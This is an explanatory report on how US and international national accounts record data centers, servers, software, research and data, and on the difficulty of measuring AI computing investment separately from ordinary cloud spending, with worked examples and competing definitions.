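# Measuring AI computing investment separately from general cloud spending in official statistics

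## How national accounts record a data center, its servers and its customers

National accounts are the statistics from which governments derive gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a quarter or a year. Most countries follow an international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The United States keeps its own version, the National Income and Product Accounts (NIPA), which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in the Department of Commerce compiles. The accounts already include spending on data centers, servers, software and research for artificial intelligence (AI), but they have no line that separates it from spending on ordinary cloud computing, the older business in which companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers for websites, file storage and company databases. These companies, known as hyperscalers because of the size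 of their data centers, build for both purposes, often on the same site.

### Final spending and what drops out of it

The usual formula for GDP adds up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is what households consume, I is private investment, G is what governments spend on consumption and investment, X is exports and M is imports. The sum includes only purchases by final users. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a BEA working paper by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), describes two other ways to calculate the same total. One subtracts from each producer's output the goods and services it used up, then adds together the remainders, called "value added". The other adds up incomes: pay, profits and other operating surplus, taxes less subsidies, and an allowance for wear on capital. In principle the three totals are equal, but the source data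 differ, and BEA's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* puts the income total for 2024 about 296 billion dollars below the spending total. That discrepancy is larger than total US business investment in computers that year.

When a business buys an asset that it will use in production for more than a year, such as a server, the purchase is fixed investment and counts toward I in the GDP formula. When it buys something that it uses up in making something else, such as the electricity that runs the server, the purchase is an intermediate input. The formula leaves out intermediate inputs because their value is already included in the price of the finished product.

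In one example from Highfill and colleagues, a telecommunications company pays a software house 100 dollars for a customer-service application with AI in it. The software house spends 20 on inputs such as rent and power and adds 80 of value itself. Investment and GDP both rise by 100. In another example, a software house pays 25 dollars for three months' use of an AI code generator, writes a program with it, and sells the program for 100. The 25 is an intermediate input, so GDP rises by 100, of which the supplier of the code generator earned 25 and the software house 75. Adding the two sales together would give 125 and count the code generator twice.

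Own-account investment is an asset that an organisation makes for its own use. Because nobody sells the asset, it has no price, and statisticians usually value it at the sum of its production costs. Suppose the telecommunications company develops its customer-service application in house, with 50 dollars of research and 50 of programming. Both amounts go into I, and GDP rises by 100 dollars, just as if the company had bought the application. If the company instead rented a finished application by the month, it would invest nothing. BEA estimates the programming part from data on how many people work in software occupations, so the recorded investment in much of the software an AI developer writes for itself is based on head counts and pay rates.

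Supply and use tables link the totals for spending, production and income. The supply side shows which industries make each product and how much of it is imported. The use side shows who buys it, either as an intermediate input or for final use. The US tables have thousands of product categories, and their level of detail depends on the source data rather than on how important the products are. Highfill and colleagues found three categories for powered woodworking saw blades, one for all engineering services and none for AI alone.

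When a theme cuts across the categories in the national accounts, a statistical agency can compile a satellite account, which regroups existing activity around the theme without changing GDP. BEA has done this for tourism, outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy, the last of which made up 10.0 percent of GDP in 2022. The compilers choose the product categories that belong to the theme, estimate the relevant share of any category that is too broad, and then use the supply and use tables to work out which industries produced the output and what they paid their workers. An AI account would depend almost entirely on the estimated shares, because every relevant category also includes non-AI activity.

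### Where AI computing sits now

The national accounts record AI spending in five categories. Highfill and colleagues write, "We do not view AI itself as an asset type." The data center building is a nonresidential structure, and BEA takes most of its figures for structures from the Census Bureau's survey of construction work. Servers count as "computers and peripheral equipment", including those that hold accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do many calculations in parallel and run most large AI models. Switches and routers are communication equipment, which BEA's main GDP tables include in "other" information processing equipment along with medical instruments and office machines. Programs count as software. Most of the work of inventing new models and chips counts as research and development.

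The computers line therefore includes every laptop, printer and payroll server that a US business buys, as well as racks of accelerators. In the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, gave the same figure as the growth of "AI equipment spending". Accelerators probably did drive most of that growth, but the figure covers all computers and related equipment.

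BEA could not easily relabel the line because of how it estimates the figure. For equipment, it mostly uses what it calls the commodity-flow method instead of asking buyers. It starts with domestic manufacturers' shipments, adds imports, subtracts exports, and assigns the rest to domestic buyers. Imports have dominated lately. Inside the Suits' *Said equipment investment hit a record, growing 16.6% a year*, an article on a small fact-checking site, quotes BEA's release of October 29, 2026, in which the agency said that computers led the rise in equipment investment and that the estimate rested "primarily on data for imports". A customs form gives a machine's type, value and country of origin, but not the work it will do, which the owner may change from one week to the next.

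### A campus for 1,000 million dollars

"Cloud spending" can mean cloud investment, which is what a provider spends on its own data centers, or cloud services spending, which is what customers then pay to use them. Customers' payments cover the provider's investment over several years, so adding the two together counts much of the same computing twice.

In a hypothetical example, a US provider builds a data center campus for $1 billion. US firms supply the building and its power equipment, and all the machines are imported. For simplicity, the example counts the power equipment as part of the structure.

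| Part of the campus | Cost (million dollars) | Origin | Line in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power equipment | 150 | Home | Structures |
| Accelerator servers | 600 | Abroad | Computers and peripheral equipment |
| Ordinary servers | 150 | Abroad | Computers and peripheral equipment |
| Storage and networking | 100 | Abroad | Storage under computers, networking under communication equipment |
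| Total | 1,000 | 850 of it from abroad | |

Investment rises by 1,000 and imports rise by 850, so:

change in GDP = 1,000 − 850 = 150

The 150 is what US builders and equipment makers produced, assuming they used no foreign materials. Buying foreign servers does not reduce GDP, even though BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". The subtraction only removes the 850 of foreign production already counted in investment. Without the campus, GDP would have been 150 lower.

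The provider knows that it paid 600 for accelerator servers and 150 for ordinary ones. The published figures combine these into 750 and include that amount in a total with storage and other buyers' laptops, so accelerator spending can't be seen separately.

Something close to this offset appears in the data. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn breaks down US growth in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in computers and software added about as much as imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors subtracted. The match is only rough, because the investment figure includes software, much of it written in the United States, and the import figure includes loose chips that US factories put into other products. Still, because BEA estimates so much of computer investment from import records, a surge in imported servers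 will raise both investment and imports more or less automatically.

Once the campus opens, a parcel company pays the provider 10 million dollars a year for accelerator time to plan its routes. The provider buys 3 million of electricity to supply it. The parcel company sells 60 million of deliveries to households and, we assume, buys nothing else from other firms. The deliveries are the only final purchase, so the spending formula records 60 million in C and leaves out the rental payment. The production route gives the same total, with the power company adding 3 million, the provider 7 million and the parcel company 50 million.

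If the parcel company sold the same 60 million of deliveries before it rented any computing, renting it leaves GDP unchanged. The provider and the power company gain 10 million of value added between them, and the parcel company loses 10 million. If better routes bring in another 15 million of sales, GDP rises by 15 million, but the accounts record the increase as parcel deliveries, and readers could not trace it to a data center.

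A household, by contrast, is a final user. If it pays 20 dollars a month for a chatbot, or 240 dollars a year, and the chatbot company spends 100 dollars of that renting the same campus, consumption (C) and GDP both rise by 240 dollars. The campus and its suppliers account for 100 dollars of that value, and the chatbot company for 140. An hour on the same accelerator can therefore be an intermediate input or part of a final purchase, depending on who the final customer is. A government agency's rental would enter GDP through government spending (G), and a foreign company's through exports (X).

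Households' subscriptions have no line of their own either. Some of them seem to be recorded under consumer spending on "computer software and accessories". BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced a new price index for that category, which includes producer prices for hosting and other IT infrastructure services. BEA would have little reason to include hosting prices unless the category covered households' payments for software that runs on someone else's computers.

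### The size of the US categories

The table gives the main private investment lines in billions of current dollars. The 2024 figures for the broad groups come from BEA's summary of its methods. The 2025 totals come from DBnomics' *Table 1.5.5. Gross Domestic Product, Expanded Detail*, a copy of BEA's February 2026 table. The figures for computers come from the *Private fixed investment* series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and those for information processing equipment as a whole come from FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series. The 2025 software figure is FRED's combined series for information processing equipment and software, minus that equipment.

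| Private fixed investment | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,205.8 | 5,446.5 |
| Nonresidential | 4,023.0 | 4,254.4 |
| Information processing equipment | 501.1 | 626.6 |
| of which computers and peripheral equipment | 178.7 | 270.8 |
| of which other, including communication equipment | 322.4 | 355.8 |
| Software | 693.0 | 754.8 |

All nonresidential structures, from shops to oil wells, came to $934.8 billion in 2024, and research and development came to $796.5 billion. These figures all predate BEA's latest annual revision. According to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*, the revision of September 30, 2026 covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026, so the current figures will differ somewhat.

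Investment in computers is small but growing very fast. Computers made up 3.4 percent of private fixed investment in 2024 but accounted for 38 percent of its increase between 2024 and 2025, or 92 billion of 241 billion dollars. At 271 billion dollars, they were still only about 0.9 percent of GDP in 2025. Software investment was nearly three times as large and grew by about 9 percent.

The annual figures understate the level that investment in computers had reached by the end of the year. BEA reports quarterly amounts at an annual rate, which is what the year's total would be if every quarter matched that one. On that basis, the quarterly version of FRED's *Private fixed investment* series for computers rose from 186 billion dollars in the last quarter of 2024 to 326 billion in the last quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it was 73 percent higher than a year earlier, according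 to FRED. Inside the Suits calculated from BEA's October data that total equipment investment rose by 297 billion dollars at an annual rate between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and that information processing equipment accounted for 214 billion of the rise.

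## How software, research and data came to be counted as investment

Software and research together made up 29 percent of US private fixed investment in 2024. BEA counted hardly any software as investment until 1999, and no research until 2013. Companies had been paying for both for decades, but BEA treated the spending as an input, like the electricity that runs a server, and left it out of GDP.

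The 2025 edition of the international standard also treats data as investment when an organisation produces it for its own use, and BEA plans to follow in 2028. Economists have argued that spending on staff training, reorganisation and brands should count as investment too, but GDP still excludes almost all of it.

| Spending | Earlier treatment | International standard | US accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
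| Software | Input, unless it came installed on a new machine | 1993 | 1999 |
| Research and development | Input for businesses, consumption for governments | 2008 | 2013 |
| Training, organisation and brands | Current expense | Left out | Left out |
| An organisation's own data | Current expense | 2025 | Planned for 2028 |

To count software, research and data as investment, statisticians had to estimate the value of things that companies mostly make for themselves and that no invoice or customs form identifies. Separating AI computing from cloud computing poses a similar but not identical problem.

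### Software

Before the 1999 change, software counted as investment only if it came installed on a new computer (St. Louis Fed, 1999). The rule suited the mainframe era, when businesses bought machines and programs together. With personal computers, companies increasingly bought programs separately. A word processor that came with a new PC then counted as investment, while the same program bought separately counted as an input, like paper.

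*A Preview of the Comprehensive Revision*, by Moulton, Parker and Seskin, gives BEA's reasons for counting software as investment. Software serves its owner for more than a year, as other fixed assets do. Counting it would end the inconsistent treatment of bundled and other software and bring the US accounts closer to those of other countries. The 1993 SNA had already added software to investment, together with databases and artistic works. BEA added software in 1999 and left the other two for later.

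Before the new figures came out, IndustryWeek's *The Economy* carried the line "Numbers game to boost GDP" and compared software to the steel a carmaker buys, which GDP does not count separately from the car. The comparison is weak because the steel leaves the factory inside the car, while the program that schedules the assembly line is still there the next year, like the factory's robots. But critics were right that GDP would rise without anyone producing more.

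BEA needed two methods, because companies either buy software or write it. For purchases, it used the commodity-flow method, starting from the receipts that software producers reported to the Census Bureau. Parker and Grimm (2000), in *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment*, show the steps for 1992:

| Step | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Receipts of US software producers | 48.7 |
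| Less software that other manufacturers built into their products | −0.3 |
| Less exports | −2.0 |
| Plus imports | +0.4 |
| Less purchases by households | −2.3 |
| Investment (after rounding) | 44.4 |
| of which business | 33.4 |
| of which government | 11.0 |

Investment is calculated as what remains at the end, so an error in any earlier step carries into it. BEA economist Moylan describes one such error in *Estimation of Software in the U.S. National Accounts*. The 1992 figure for software built into other products was too low because the Census Bureau had not collected data on manufacturers' purchases of services, which included software. This made the estimate of software investment too high.

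Software that a company writes for itself has no receipts, so BEA counted the people who write it:

own-account software = staff × share of time on new software × wage × markup for other costs

The staff were programmers and systems analysts, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts by industry. BEA removed some of those in manufacturing, mining and business services because many of them wrote programs for sale or for use inside other products, which the receipts method already covered. The markup covered benefits, payroll taxes and inputs such as materials, rent and power.

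If an industry employs 10,000 programmers at $50,000 each, their pay totals $500 million. If they spend half their time on new software, $250 million of that counts toward investment. Benefits and payroll taxes might bring this to $300 million. The other inputs averaged slightly more than half of total cost, so recorded investment would be a little over $600 million.

The weakest number in the formula is the share of time. BEA's only real evidence was a study of 487 business organisations published in 1981 by the software engineer Barry Boehm. Development took 43 percent of the effort, and adding the kinds of maintenance that BEA regarded as investment raised this to 62 percent. BEA used 50 percent, a figure Parker and Grimm call "plausible-but-arbitrary". They explain that Boehm had studied mainframe computing, and that programmers probably wrote less new software once companies could buy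 packaged software. BEA also wanted a round number to show how rough the estimate was.

Own-account software came to about $54 billion in 1998, a third of all software investment. With Boehm's 62 percent it would have been about $67 billion, and BEA had no evidence to show which estimate was right. The occupational data also combined systems analysts with computer engineers and scientists, and Moylan expected that separating them would cut the head count by about 15 percent. BEA had no staffing figures yet for 1997 and 1998, so it assumed that businesses' own-account software had grown as fast as their purchases of computers.

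BEA also had to decide how quickly software loses its value, since the capital stock is past investment less depreciation. Agencies can use second-hand prices to estimate this for machines, but there is no second-hand market for software such as payroll systems. BEA assumed a life of three years for prepackaged software and five years for other software, which correspond to losses of about 55 and 33 percent a year. At those rates, prepackaged software keeps about 20 percent of its value after two years, and other software about 45 percent. According to Parker and Grimm, BEA based its assumptions on a comparison of computer and software spending, anecdotal evidence that included an informal survey of businesses, and the lives that tax law allowed.

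Seskin's *Improved Estimates of the National Income and Product Accounts* reports that counting software as investment added $15.4 billion to private investment for 1982, $60.8 billion for 1992 and $123.4 billion for 1998. The full revision raised GDP for 1998 by $248.9 billion, or 2.9 percent. Changes of definition, mostly the one for software, accounted for $169.0 billion of that, and better source data for the rest. Government agencies invested another $35.5 billion in software, but GDP already included that spending as government consumption, so only the depreciation on it was new. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd quarter 1999 (advance)* (1999) shows that the revision also raised national saving for 1998 by $178.0 billion, of which software accounted for $158.9 billion.

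Parker and Grimm estimated that software contributed 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points a year to growth over 1989–98. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, connect the change to an old puzzle. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had been a major source of growth. By then BEA had started counting software, and statisticians had better price indexes for computers and more years of data. But businesses had also sped up their investment, so it is unclear how much of the puzzle was due to bad measurement.

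BEA did not rely on companies' own reports of software spending because the totals were too low. The Census Bureau's 1998 survey of capital spending put software at $11.7 billion, while BEA's figure for private custom and own-account software that year was $92.2 billion. The two figures do not cover quite the same software, but Moylan attributes the low survey total mainly to bookkeeping. The Census Bureau had asked only for software that companies recorded as an asset, and had told them to leave out anything they considered intangible. Most companies recorded very little as an asset. One Fortune 500 firm treated individual purchases of $250 or less, and site licenses or bulk purchases under $10,000, as ordinary expenses. Tax returns were no better, because companies decided for themselves what was maintenance and what was a major improvement.

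To estimate software purchases between annual surveys, BEA extrapolated from past wages in the software industry. This method overstated growth in the late 1990s. In August 2001, BEA lowered its estimate of GDP growth for 1997 to 2000, and revised software figures accounted for about half of the reduction. It then switched to company receipts reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, along with data on retail sales.

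So payroll data for an occupation can stand in for missing sales data, but mostly for estimating the annual level. Payroll was a poor guide to a boom. An indicator that lags by a few quarters could distort estimates much more now, because investment in computers grew by about 52 percent in 2025 alone, while software spending grew about 12 percent a year from 1992 to 1998. Economists still disagree about the software figures. Fleming (2024) argues that BEA has understated the fall in software prices, and that a correction would raise software from 19.6 to 24.7 percent of nonresidential fixed investment.

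### Research and development

A drug company can spend a billion dollars on a compound and sell it for fifteen years, so research seems more like a long-lived asset, such as a factory, than an input that is used up, such as electricity. Yet before July 2013 BEA recorded business research as an intermediate input, and research by governments and nonprofits as consumption, according to the National Science Board's *R&D in the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2018).

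Economists had long known that it was odd not to count research as investment. *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the features that research shares with other fixed assets: it has a clear owner, lasts for years, can be used repeatedly in production, and loses value over time. The international standard made research an asset in 2008, and the US accounts followed in 2013, about two decades after BEA began studying how to record it.

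BEA spent part of that time on satellite accounts for research. It last updated these supplemental figures in December 2012, according to its *Innovation Account* page, which collects this work. By the time BEA added research to GDP, it had already publicly worked out industry detail and output prices.

As with own-account software, BEA values most research at the sum of its costs, but the cost figures come from a different source. The National Science Foundation has commissioned surveys of companies' research spending since the 1950s, and since 1963 the Frascati Manual, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, has given countries a common definition of research. BEA therefore did not have to estimate what share of a chemist's time went into research. It mainly had to fit the survey totals to the national accounts, for example by not counting a programmer's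 work on a research project as both research and software.

Survey questions work best when companies already have the answers for their own purposes. This is probably another reason the survey worked, besides its length. US accounting rules require listed companies to disclose their research spending, and a tax credit gives them a reason to track it. But most companies had no reason to add up what they spent on software, and when the Census Bureau asked in 1998, the answers were nearly useless.

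Depreciation remained a problem because research, like a payroll system, has little or no resale market. BEA settled on rates that differ by industry, from about 10 percent a year for pharmaceutical research to about 40 percent for research by computer makers. At those rates, pharmaceutical research keeps about 59 percent of its value after five years, and computer makers' research keeps about 8 percent. The rates come from models of how research adds to profits. BEA's page lists a paper on the subject from August 2016, three years after research was added to GDP.

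The change raised 2012 GDP by about $400 billion, or 2.5 percent, a somewhat larger percentage increase than the software change had produced. In 2024, private research investment equalled about 2.7 percent of GDP.

### Training, organisation and brands

If software and research count as investment because they pay off over several years, much other business spending should count too. The economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel made this argument most fully, in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009) and an earlier paper. They defined investment as any spending that gives up consumption now to have more later. They sorted business intangibles into computerised information, innovative property such as research and designs, and "economic competencies", which cover brands, staff training and the way a company organises its work.

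"Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth" (2009), by Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel, estimated that around 2003 the official US figures still left out as much as $800 billion a year of business investment in intangible assets, and more than $3 trillion of the resulting capital. With that capital included, output per worker grew faster, and growth in capital per worker became the main reason for it.

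Their methods closely resemble BEA's. For organisational capital that a company builds itself, they adapted the formula used for programmers, counting 20 percent of managers' pay on the assumption that managers spend about a fifth of their time improving the organisation. They also had to choose depreciation rates, and used 60 percent a year for brands and 40 percent for training and organisation.

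There is a decent case against counting reorganisation, staff training and advertising as investment. A company owns the program its programmer writes and can copy it, but a manager who reorganises a warehouse leaves behind new working habits, which are harder to own or copy. Staff can take their training to a competitor, so the company's ownership of it is much weaker than its ownership of a patent. Advertising may only move customers from one brand to another, which benefits the company but adds little to what the country can produce. Such spending may still have lasting effects, but it is hard to say who owns the resulting asset and when it is used up.

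BEA took intangibles seriously. Its innovation page lists an advisory committee's report on measuring innovation and a January 2009 article on measuring intangibles. In 2013, however, it added research and artistic originals to investment and left out training, organisation and brands. National accountants had by then been aware of the case for including these for about a decade, and more than another decade has passed since. The conceptual argument for training is about as strong as the one for software was, but training has no data source like Census receipts or a survey going back to the 1950s. I also doubt that BEA could have added hundreds of billions of dollars to GDP on the basis of a 20 percent share of managers' time that had little evidence behind it.

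### An organisation's own data

The 2008 SNA allowed a database developed for sale to count as an asset but treated the data a company gathered for its own use as an expense. A BEA paper pointed out this inconsistency in 2019, and Statistics Canada published experimental estimates of the value of data the same year. The 2025 SNA made data gathered for a company's own use an asset. Arora (2026), who directs BEA, compares a manufacturer's sensor readings to a farmer's tractor because owners use both for years to help make what they sell. BEA plans to make the change in its 2028 update, slightly ahead of the 2029–2030 window that the United Nations has set for national statistical offices.

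*Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón 2026) sets out BEA's proposed method, which defines data as digital records of observable phenomena. These records count as an asset only if their owner uses them for more than a year. The method treats producing data as investment, but not analysing it. Records that arise as a by-product, such as a payroll file, count only if the company deliberately stores or organises them for some other use. Data for research stays in the research category, so a data set a company assembles to train a model in the course of research would probably count as research.

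The formula is the one for own-account software, applied to many more occupations:

data investment = sum over occupations of (staff × wage × involvement rate) × markup

An involvement rate is the share of an occupation's working time that goes into making data assets. BEA has no time diaries, so it first uses occupation descriptions to pick the occupations that plausibly produce data. Then, using a large sample of online job advertisements, it calculates the fraction of each occupation's advertisements that mention a relevant skill, such as digitisation or database management. It rounds the result to the nearest 5 percent, sets anything below 10 percent to zero and caps the rest at 90 percent.

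The next step corrects for people whose work BEA already counts elsewhere. If an occupation has a rate of 40 percent, and 20 percent of its members mainly do research, the corrected rate is 40 × (1 − 0.20) = 32 percent. A similar correction removes time that already counts as software. The final rates are 90 percent for data entry keyers, 60 for database administrators, 40 for data scientists, 30 for accountants and 10 for software developers.

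The markup converts labor cost into total cost. BEA divides the gross output of two industries (data processing and hosting, and computer programming) by what those industries pay their workers, and averages the ratio over ten years. This average has stayed between 1.5 and 2.25. If it were 2, an accountant who costs $100,000 a year would add 0.30 × 100,000 × 2 = $60,000 to data investment.

To depreciate data, BEA assumes it lasts five years and divides a standard factor of 1.65 by that life, which gives a rate of about a third a year. It uses the same rate for custom software, without separate evidence that customer records lose value as fast as programs do.

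On this basis, investment in data and databases rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, including government. The 2024 figure is about 3 percent of GDP and nearly five times what US businesses invested in computers that year. The stock of data was worth $1,966 billion at the end of the period. Counting data this way raises average GDP growth over 2002–2024 only slightly, from 2.14 to 2.21 percent a year, because data investment was already large at the start and has not grown much faster than the economy.

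The weakest step is converting advertisements into hours. If 40 percent of the advertisements for a job mention a data skill, the method treats 40 percent of the working time in that job as data production, though workers in that job might spend all their time on it or an afternoon a month. Boehm's study was old and covered only mainframe shops, but it measured how programmers' effort was divided. The estimates also depend heavily on which work counts as data production. An earlier version by Santiago Calderón and Rassier (2022) applied a markup to the pay for data-related work in the business sector. After comments, BEA excluded data analysis, tightened the corrections for double counting and added government.

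Because of the markup, spending on AI hardware in one industry can raise the recorded value of data in others. The hosting industry includes companies that rent out computers. As they fill their data centers with accelerators, their output is likely to grow faster than their payroll, which would raise the ratio of output to pay. BEA applies that ratio to every industry, so the recorded value of a bookkeeper's files would rise too. The ten-year average slows this increase but does not stop it.

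### Servers already count

The dispute over software, research and data was about whether the spending was investment at all, and the answer changed GDP. Servers are already accepted as investment, and the open question is what they are used for. Classifying the accelerator servers on the $1 billion campus as AI and the ordinary ones as cloud would not change investment, imports or GDP.

This makes the task easier in some ways. Servers have prices, so statisticians don't have to add up programmers' pay and guess at a markup. An agency could also publish the split as a supplementary table and correct it later without revising GDP. But it also removes some of the pressure to act. Software and data came into the accounts partly because the international standard had changed and countries wanted comparable GDP figures. Leaving out the split between AI and cloud doesn't distort any country's GDP,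 so agencies won't face an SNA deadline for producing it.

The time-share method can also be applied to AI computing, with machine hours in place of working hours. Statisticians have one advantage over BEA in 1999, because cloud providers' systems log what each machine does, and no such log existed for programmers. But the share is less stable. BEA could apply 50 percent to every industry and every year because programmers' habits changed slowly. An owner can move an accelerator to a different kind of work overnight, so a share measured in January may be wrong by June.

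A company that spends months of computing time training a model may use that model for a year or longer, or may replace it after a few months. Whether the model counts as an asset, separate from the servers that produced it, depends on how broadly AI computing investment is defined.

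## What counts as AI computing investment

Before a statistical agency can publish a figure for AI computing investment, it has to decide which purchases to count. It could classify them by the type of product, how it is used, or who buys it.

Under an asset definition, AI computing investment is the full price of accelerators and of whatever a company installs to run them, such as host servers, the network that links them, cooling and the building. It excludes all other spending. The statistical agency classifies each asset once, at purchase, and does not revise the figure if the owner later uses the machines for something else.

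Under a use definition, any asset can count, in proportion to the AI work it does:

AI computing investment = sum over all assets of (price × share of the asset's work that is AI)

Hardware of any type counts as AI investment in proportion to the time it spends on AI work. An accelerator that spends a tenth of its time rendering films therefore counts at 90 percent of its price, while an office server that spends a tenth of its time running a language model counts at 10 percent.

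Under an investor definition, the agency lists AI firms and counts all their fixed investment, including offices, laptops and servers that never run a model. It excludes all investment by other firms.

The definitions can give very different totals for the hypothetical $1 billion campus. It has $600 million of accelerator servers and $150 million of ordinary servers, plus a building, storage and a network that both share. Excluding the shared parts, the asset definition gives $600 million. If the accelerators spend 80 percent of their time on AI and the ordinary servers 10 percent, the use definition gives 600 × 0.80 + 150 × 0.10 = $495 million. The investor definition gives the full $1 billion if the provider is on the list and nothing if it isn't.

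*Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an OECD working paper on European Union countries, uses a definition similar to the use definition. It multiplies broad categories of spending by "AI intensity coefficients", which represent AI's share. The coefficients come from patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics, so they reflect how prominent AI is in a country's research, teaching and hiring, which could differ a lot from the share of its computers that run AI. The total also includes spending on skills, which the national accounts do not count as investment.

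### Four official definitions of AI

An agency would need a test for AI work to apply the use definition, or a list of AI equipment to apply the asset definition. Highfill and colleagues compare four official definitions of AI, none of which includes such a list.

The Census Bureau defines AI as computer systems and software that can do "tasks normally requiring human intelligence". Its examples include speech recognition, data analytics and predictive analytics, so an ordinary server that forecasts a shop's sales would probably qualify.

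The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes AI as "software and/or hardware that can learn" to solve complex problems, make predictions or do tasks that need human-like perception or reasoning. An accelerator can't learn until someone loads a program onto it, and the "and/or" leaves open whether the accelerator counts by itself.

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This seems to include the computer as well as the program. But a chatbot runs on a data center, a network and the user's phone, and the definition gives no basis for counting some of these and not others.

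The US Patent and Trademark Office counts a patent as AI if it contains at least one of eight technologies, including "AI hardware." That category comes closest to naming equipment, but the office made the list to sort inventions, and statisticians can't tell from a chip patent which servers contain the chip. The list is also broad. By the office's count, AI appeared in 9 percent of patent applications in 2002 and nearly 16 percent in 2018, well before chatbots became popular.

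All four definitions describe what a system can do, which doesn't settle how to classify an accelerator that can switch between AI and other work. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, acknowledge that BEA still needs an operational definition specifying which products and industries to include. On data centers, they suggest only that one could argue for including their construction. Two months later Arora, BEA's director, listed data center construction first among the activities that make up AI production, followed by algorithm development and energy use. BEA seems to have decided to include construction, though the official definitions of AI had not changed. Arora's list covers production, which is wider than investment because it includes inputs such as electricity.

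BEA plans to publish experimental statistics on the size of this part of the economy in 2026. It now calls this part the "SI economy" because an executive order of September 29, 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

### AI as a line within software

The 2025 SNA treats AI as software, so that the definition fits the existing list of assets and avoids the question of whether to count equipment. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note for the update by the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts, explains this choice. The group accepts that one could argue for including hardware, but limits AI to software "for pragmatic and analytical reasons". It defines AI as a computer program that operates a system capable of human-like recognition, reasoning, communication and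 prediction.

The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft of the new standard's chapter on digitalisation, follows the note. It classifies AI as a special type of software, even when a system includes data and hardware, because software controls the system. Equipment with built-in AI, such as a self-driving tractor, is still classified as equipment.

The *Background document to the report of the Intersecretariat Working Group* (2024) contains the new list of assets. Its category "Computer software, including artificial intelligence systems" has an "of which" line for AI, which lets a country show AI separately within the total. The category for computers and communication equipment has no such line, so a country could follow the 2025 SNA exactly and publish a figure for AI investment that excludes servers.

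The list could have included an "of which" line for accelerators, since it already has such lines for electric vehicles and nuclear fusion equipment. A statistician can recognise an accelerator about as easily as an electric vehicle, without knowing how its owner uses it. A line for accelerators would amount to a narrow, asset-based definition of AI computing investment.

Even the software line met resistance. The Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the National Accounts* (2022) reports on a worldwide consultation in which 38 of 48 respondents agreed to name AI in the software category. The other 10 disagreed, including six of the ten EU respondents. Cyprus thought the information would be complicated to collect. Romania expected companies to misunderstand the question and report the same software twice. Germany rated the topic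 as low in relevance, partly because the change would hardly affect GDP. The United States agreed to an "of which" line "to the extent possible". The draft chapter encourages countries to report AI separately but does not require it.

Highfill and colleagues at BEA argue that AI is not itself an asset type, which seems to contradict the new SNA. Both classify accelerators as computers, but they differ over programs and research. The BEA economists divide AI spending among research, software and equipment according to what the money buys, whereas the SNA calls for a visible AI line within software. BEA could publish such a line without accepting that AI is a separate kind of asset.

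### Hard cases

The official definitions don't specify which equipment counts as AI computing investment, so the choice among the asset, use and investor definitions has to depend on how well each one classifies purchases that are hard to categorize.

| Case | By asset | By use | By investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for film graphics or weather simulation | In | Out | Depends on the owner |
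| Recommendation system on ordinary servers | Out | In | Depends on the owner |
| Ordinary processors inside an AI cluster | In, if installed to serve accelerators | In | Depends on the owner |
| Chip designed in-house | In, possibly without the design cost | The same | In, with the design cost |
| Power plant for one campus | Depends on where the agency stops | In, for the power that AI uses | In only if an AI firm owns it |
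| Cluster moved to general use after three years | In | Partly in | No change |
| Domestic lab renting computers abroad | Out | Out | Out |

Accelerators were developed from graphics chips, and film studios and weather services still buy them for work other than AI. Under the asset definition, these purchases count as AI investment and inflate the total. The error is probably small in the United States, where AI dominates demand for the most expensive accelerators, but it could be large in a country whose biggest buyer is a weather service. The use definition excludes these purchases if the statistical agency can tell simulation from AI. If a weather service starts making its forecasts with a neural network trained on past weather, its spending on the same chips counts as AI under the use definition, even though it still produces forecasts.

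Recommendation systems also complicate the use definition. The Intersecretariat Working Group gives Netflix, YouTube and Facebook as examples of companies that use AI to choose content for each user, and the UN draft lists personalised recommendations among AI applications. Such systems existed long before chatbots, often on ordinary servers, so a consistent series under the use definition would include part of what these companies spent on servers years ago. That is defensible, but the total would not show the growth of spending on large language models. To show it, the agency would have to publish generative AI and older machine learning separately.

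Accelerators also depend on ordinary processors, which load data and assign work. The price of an accelerator server includes the processors inside it, and the asset definition can cover nearby racks that prepare training data. The boundary is harder to draw for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent may write a program and then test it on ordinary cloud servers. The language model runs on accelerators, but the test is the same one a human programmer would run. If the agency counts work started by an AI system as AI work, the share of ordinary servers counted as AI could rise quickly as companies give agents more to do.

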